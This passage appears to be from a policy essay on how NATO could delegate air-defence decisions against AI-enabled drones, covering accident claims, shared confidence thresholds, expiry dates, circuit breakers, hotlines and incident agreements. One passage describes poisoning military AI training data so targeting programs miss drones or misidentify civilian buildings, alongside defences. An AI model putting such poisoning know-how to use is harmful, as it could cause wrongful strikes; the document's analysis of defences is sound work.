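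The function lost is probably a better basis for a threshold than the method of attack. A data centre failure does almost no harm in a quiet period if a backup takes over within a minute, but people may die if the same failure leaves air defences unable to track 60 approaching drones. However, a defender who has just lost the air picture will struggle to find out why. Complex software can fail without an attack, and Kunertova wants NATO to be able to distinguish such failures from interference.

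Until it can, the delegated response should protect the system without punishing anyone. An officer could disconnect the suspect software, switch off automatic fire and move to a backup. An enemy might exploit this rule by making sound software look suspect, so the backup has to be good enough to fight with. Kunertova recommends that NATO rehearse with secondary systems rather than assume the main one will survive.

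Poisoned data is harder to handle because the damage may appear long after the attack. An enemy who slips false examples into training data can teach a program to miss a certain drone or to mistake a civilian building for a military one. In one experiment Lin-Greenberg cites, researchers made an algorithm read stop signs as speed limits. He warns that allies who pool data also share each other's weaknesses, and that an enemy will look for the country with the poorest protection. If each of 32 allies had a 2% chance a year of letting poisoned data through, the chance of at least one doing so would be 48%. Kunertova recommends vetting the data and keeping a clear boundary between training a system and using it, so that engineers can isolate whatever is contaminated.

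She also asks whether NATO would be carrying out an offensive cyber operation if it poisoned an adversary's data, and leaves the question open. If the aim were to make weapons fail, it would be hard to call the poisoning anything else. Its effects would be hard to control, since a poisoned Russian targeting program might cause a strike on a hospital months later, during a different crisis. Allies have no reason to predelegate such an operation, because the poisoning has to happen long before it is useful, so nobody needs to decide on it within minutes.

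### Pleas of accident

Kunertova expects adversaries to describe some attacks by AI-enabled systems as accidents or a loss of control, and advises NATO not to move its red lines in response. Lin-Greenberg asked in 2020 what happens if a rival blames an attack on a flawed algorithm, and found that existing doctrine and law generally did not address the question.

A claim of accident makes no difference to interception, because an armed drone is equally dangerous whether or not anyone meant to send it. The claim should matter for retaliation, because some such claims are true, as in the case of the stray Ukrainian drones. NATO will also want others to believe it when its own crews make mistakes, as the United States did after shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. It can base its threshold on the damage done and still consider intent when it chooses a response.

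A government's behaviour after an accident is better evidence than its words. If it has lost control of its drones, it has reason to give their positions, agree to their destruction and hand over flight data. Suppose the allies think a government's claim to have lost control is equally likely to be true or false, and that honest governments hand over the data 60% of the time and dishonest ones 10%. If the government hands over the data, the chance that its claim is true rises to 86%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 31%, which is still too high to justify a strike.

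Lawfare, an American website on national security law, argues that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still without agreed rules of conduct. If an agreement required governments to report lost drones, allies could cite a specific rule that a lying government had broken.

### Why allies may read the same screen differently

In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) reports that NATO officials at Sigonella, an air station in Sicily, acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems. She imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. Such differences can waste time and ammunition, and may reduce trust between allies.

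Kreps proposes three shared levels of confidence. A high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would require human review, and a low one would require more information. Every recommendation would also include the time, model version, threshold and supporting evidence, so that investigators could reconstruct the decision.

These levels would make crews more consistent, but because of the base-rate problem, the same score can correspond to different chances that a track is hostile on different days. If developers calibrated a program on raids in which half the tracks were hostile, a track it scored at 90% would have less than a 1% chance of being hostile on a day when only one track in 1,000 is. Allies would need to agree on separate levels for quiet days and raids, and on who declares that a raid has begun. They would also have to set higher levels for actions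 that could do more harm if mistaken, so that a score that justifies jamming is not enough to justify shooting down a crewed aircraft.

Some of the disagreement is political. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 21% of Canadians, 25% of Americans, 40% of Poles and 43% of Turks said they trusted artificial intelligence. Another survey found that 72% of Germans and 52% of Americans opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Lin-Greenberg suggests that a government facing such opposition might refuse to let an ally use these weapons on its territory. The surveys are old and covered the public, not air defence officers, and the war in Ukraine may have changed opinions. But they help explain why governments might choose different settings for the same software.

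Lin-Greenberg adds that allies usually reach decisions by bargaining, and that AI leaves them less time to do so. An agreement lets allies bargain earlier, in calmer conditions, but does not make the bargaining easier, and a text that all 32 allies can accept may be too vague to use. A regional group could begin with a more precise text. Trabucco and Larsen similarly urge Denmark to work more closely on decision-support software with nearby allies, particularly its Nordic neighbours.

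National laws on who may approve a shot would still apply. The agreement could list each country's restrictions so that the software doesn't assign a target to a battery that isn't allowed to fire.

An enemy that learns a precise trigger also knows how far it can go. If Russia learned that crews may fire at drones within 50 km of a listed site, it could send drones to 51 km every night and watch how the defenders react. Commanders could make this riskier by picking a new distance at random each week. If the distance ranged from 50 to 70 km, a drone 55 km from the site would be within the limit three weeks in four. Civilian pilots would need a published no-fly zone that covered the full 70 km. Allies could also jam or escort drones that stay outside the limit, so that probing always has some consequence. Kunertova wants commanders to learn to tell routine probing from preparations for a larger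 attack, which is difficult because an enemy can use the probing to hide the preparations.

### Remedies with a record and remedies without one

Armed forces already test AI decision support in joint exercises, such as Talisman Sabre in 2025, which Kreps describes. She proposes giving several units identical inputs during exercises and comparing their responses to find hidden disagreements. If one battery fires at 30 of 100 simulated tracks and its neighbour at 12, the two are following different rules, even if their orders are identical. Kunertova would add ambiguous data, damaged sensors and manipulated inputs. Ministers should take part too, because timing their responses would show how often they can decide before a drone arrives. Kreps cautions that exercises may make a system look readier than it is, since they lack the stress and unpredictability of fighting a real enemy.

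Expiry dates would force governments to review the authority they have delegated. The American nuclear orders show why such reviews matter, since officials did not remove the instruction to attack both the Soviet Union and China until 1968. AI systems need review too, and the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* recommends that armed forces keep monitoring, retesting and reapproving them after deployment. An agreement could apply this by ending a machine's authority to fire whenever someone changes its software.

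In an alliance that decides by consensus, an expiry date also shifts power between governments. Any one ally can end a 90-day authority by refusing to renew it, whereas any one ally can block the repeal of an authority with no end date. Cautious governments will therefore want an expiry date, and those closest to Russia may not. A possible compromise is to return to the previous rules when the authority expires, so that defenders can still act, though more slowly. Allies should also renew the authority well before the deadline, because an enemy could time an attack for the day it lapses.

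Stock exchanges have tested circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically, but no two opposing armies are publicly known to have agreed on one. A single country could build one into its own weapons. *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes warning systems designed to pause an engagement when they detect civilians or protected symbols. A battery could also stop after every ten automatic shots while an officer takes 20 seconds to check the results. Firing once at each of 60 drones would mean five pauses, or 100 seconds in total. A slow drone flies 5 km in that time, which is probably acceptable to the defenders, but a cruise missile flies 22 km, so this kind of circuit breaker suits slow drones much better than missiles. An enemy could also send cheap decoys to trigger the pauses.

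Hotlines have a longer record. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and India and Pakistan have one too. The Forge suggests extending such links to operational commanders, who could clear up a misunderstanding faster than presidents. American and Russian officers kept such a line open in Syria from 2015. It helped keep their aircraft apart, but it relied on honest answers. In February 2018, according to Jim Mattis, then US defence secretary, the Russian side denied that a force attacking an American-held position was theirs, and American forces bombed it. The dead included Russian mercenaries. A battery crew should therefore not wait for an answer before shooting at a drone, but a government should ask before retaliating.

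Horowitz and Scharre also suggest an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres, agreed on signals between ships and arranged regular consultations. Rules for autonomous systems could cover how they behave when they meet, how they signal their degree of autonomy and which areas they must avoid. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) develops the idea for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific and notes that hostile countries have agreed on such rules before. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, sees these confidence-building measures as more flexible than the talks on autonomous weapons, which cannot cover every risk from military AI.

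Similar agreements have had mixed results. India and China signed several to prevent fighting on their Himalayan border, and troops still clashed there in 2020. Yet both sides generally avoided firearms, as their 1996 and 2005 agreements required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths. Rules for cyberspace have done worse, partly because governments could not agree on basic definitions.

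No agreement specifically on incidents between autonomous systems appears to be in force, and little work has gone into designing one. Founders Pledge's account of a CNAS workshop it funded, *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, quotes a participant who believed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before it.

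The rules could help defenders recognise an attack even though an attacker would ignore them. Suppose one in 100 drones crossing a border is attacking and the rest are strays. If an agreement kept 90 of the 99 strays away, one in ten of the remaining drones would be attacking, and a crew would have much better reason to fire. The full benefit would require Russia's cooperation, but NATO could begin alone by keeping its own autonomous drones a published distance from the border and promising to report any it loses.
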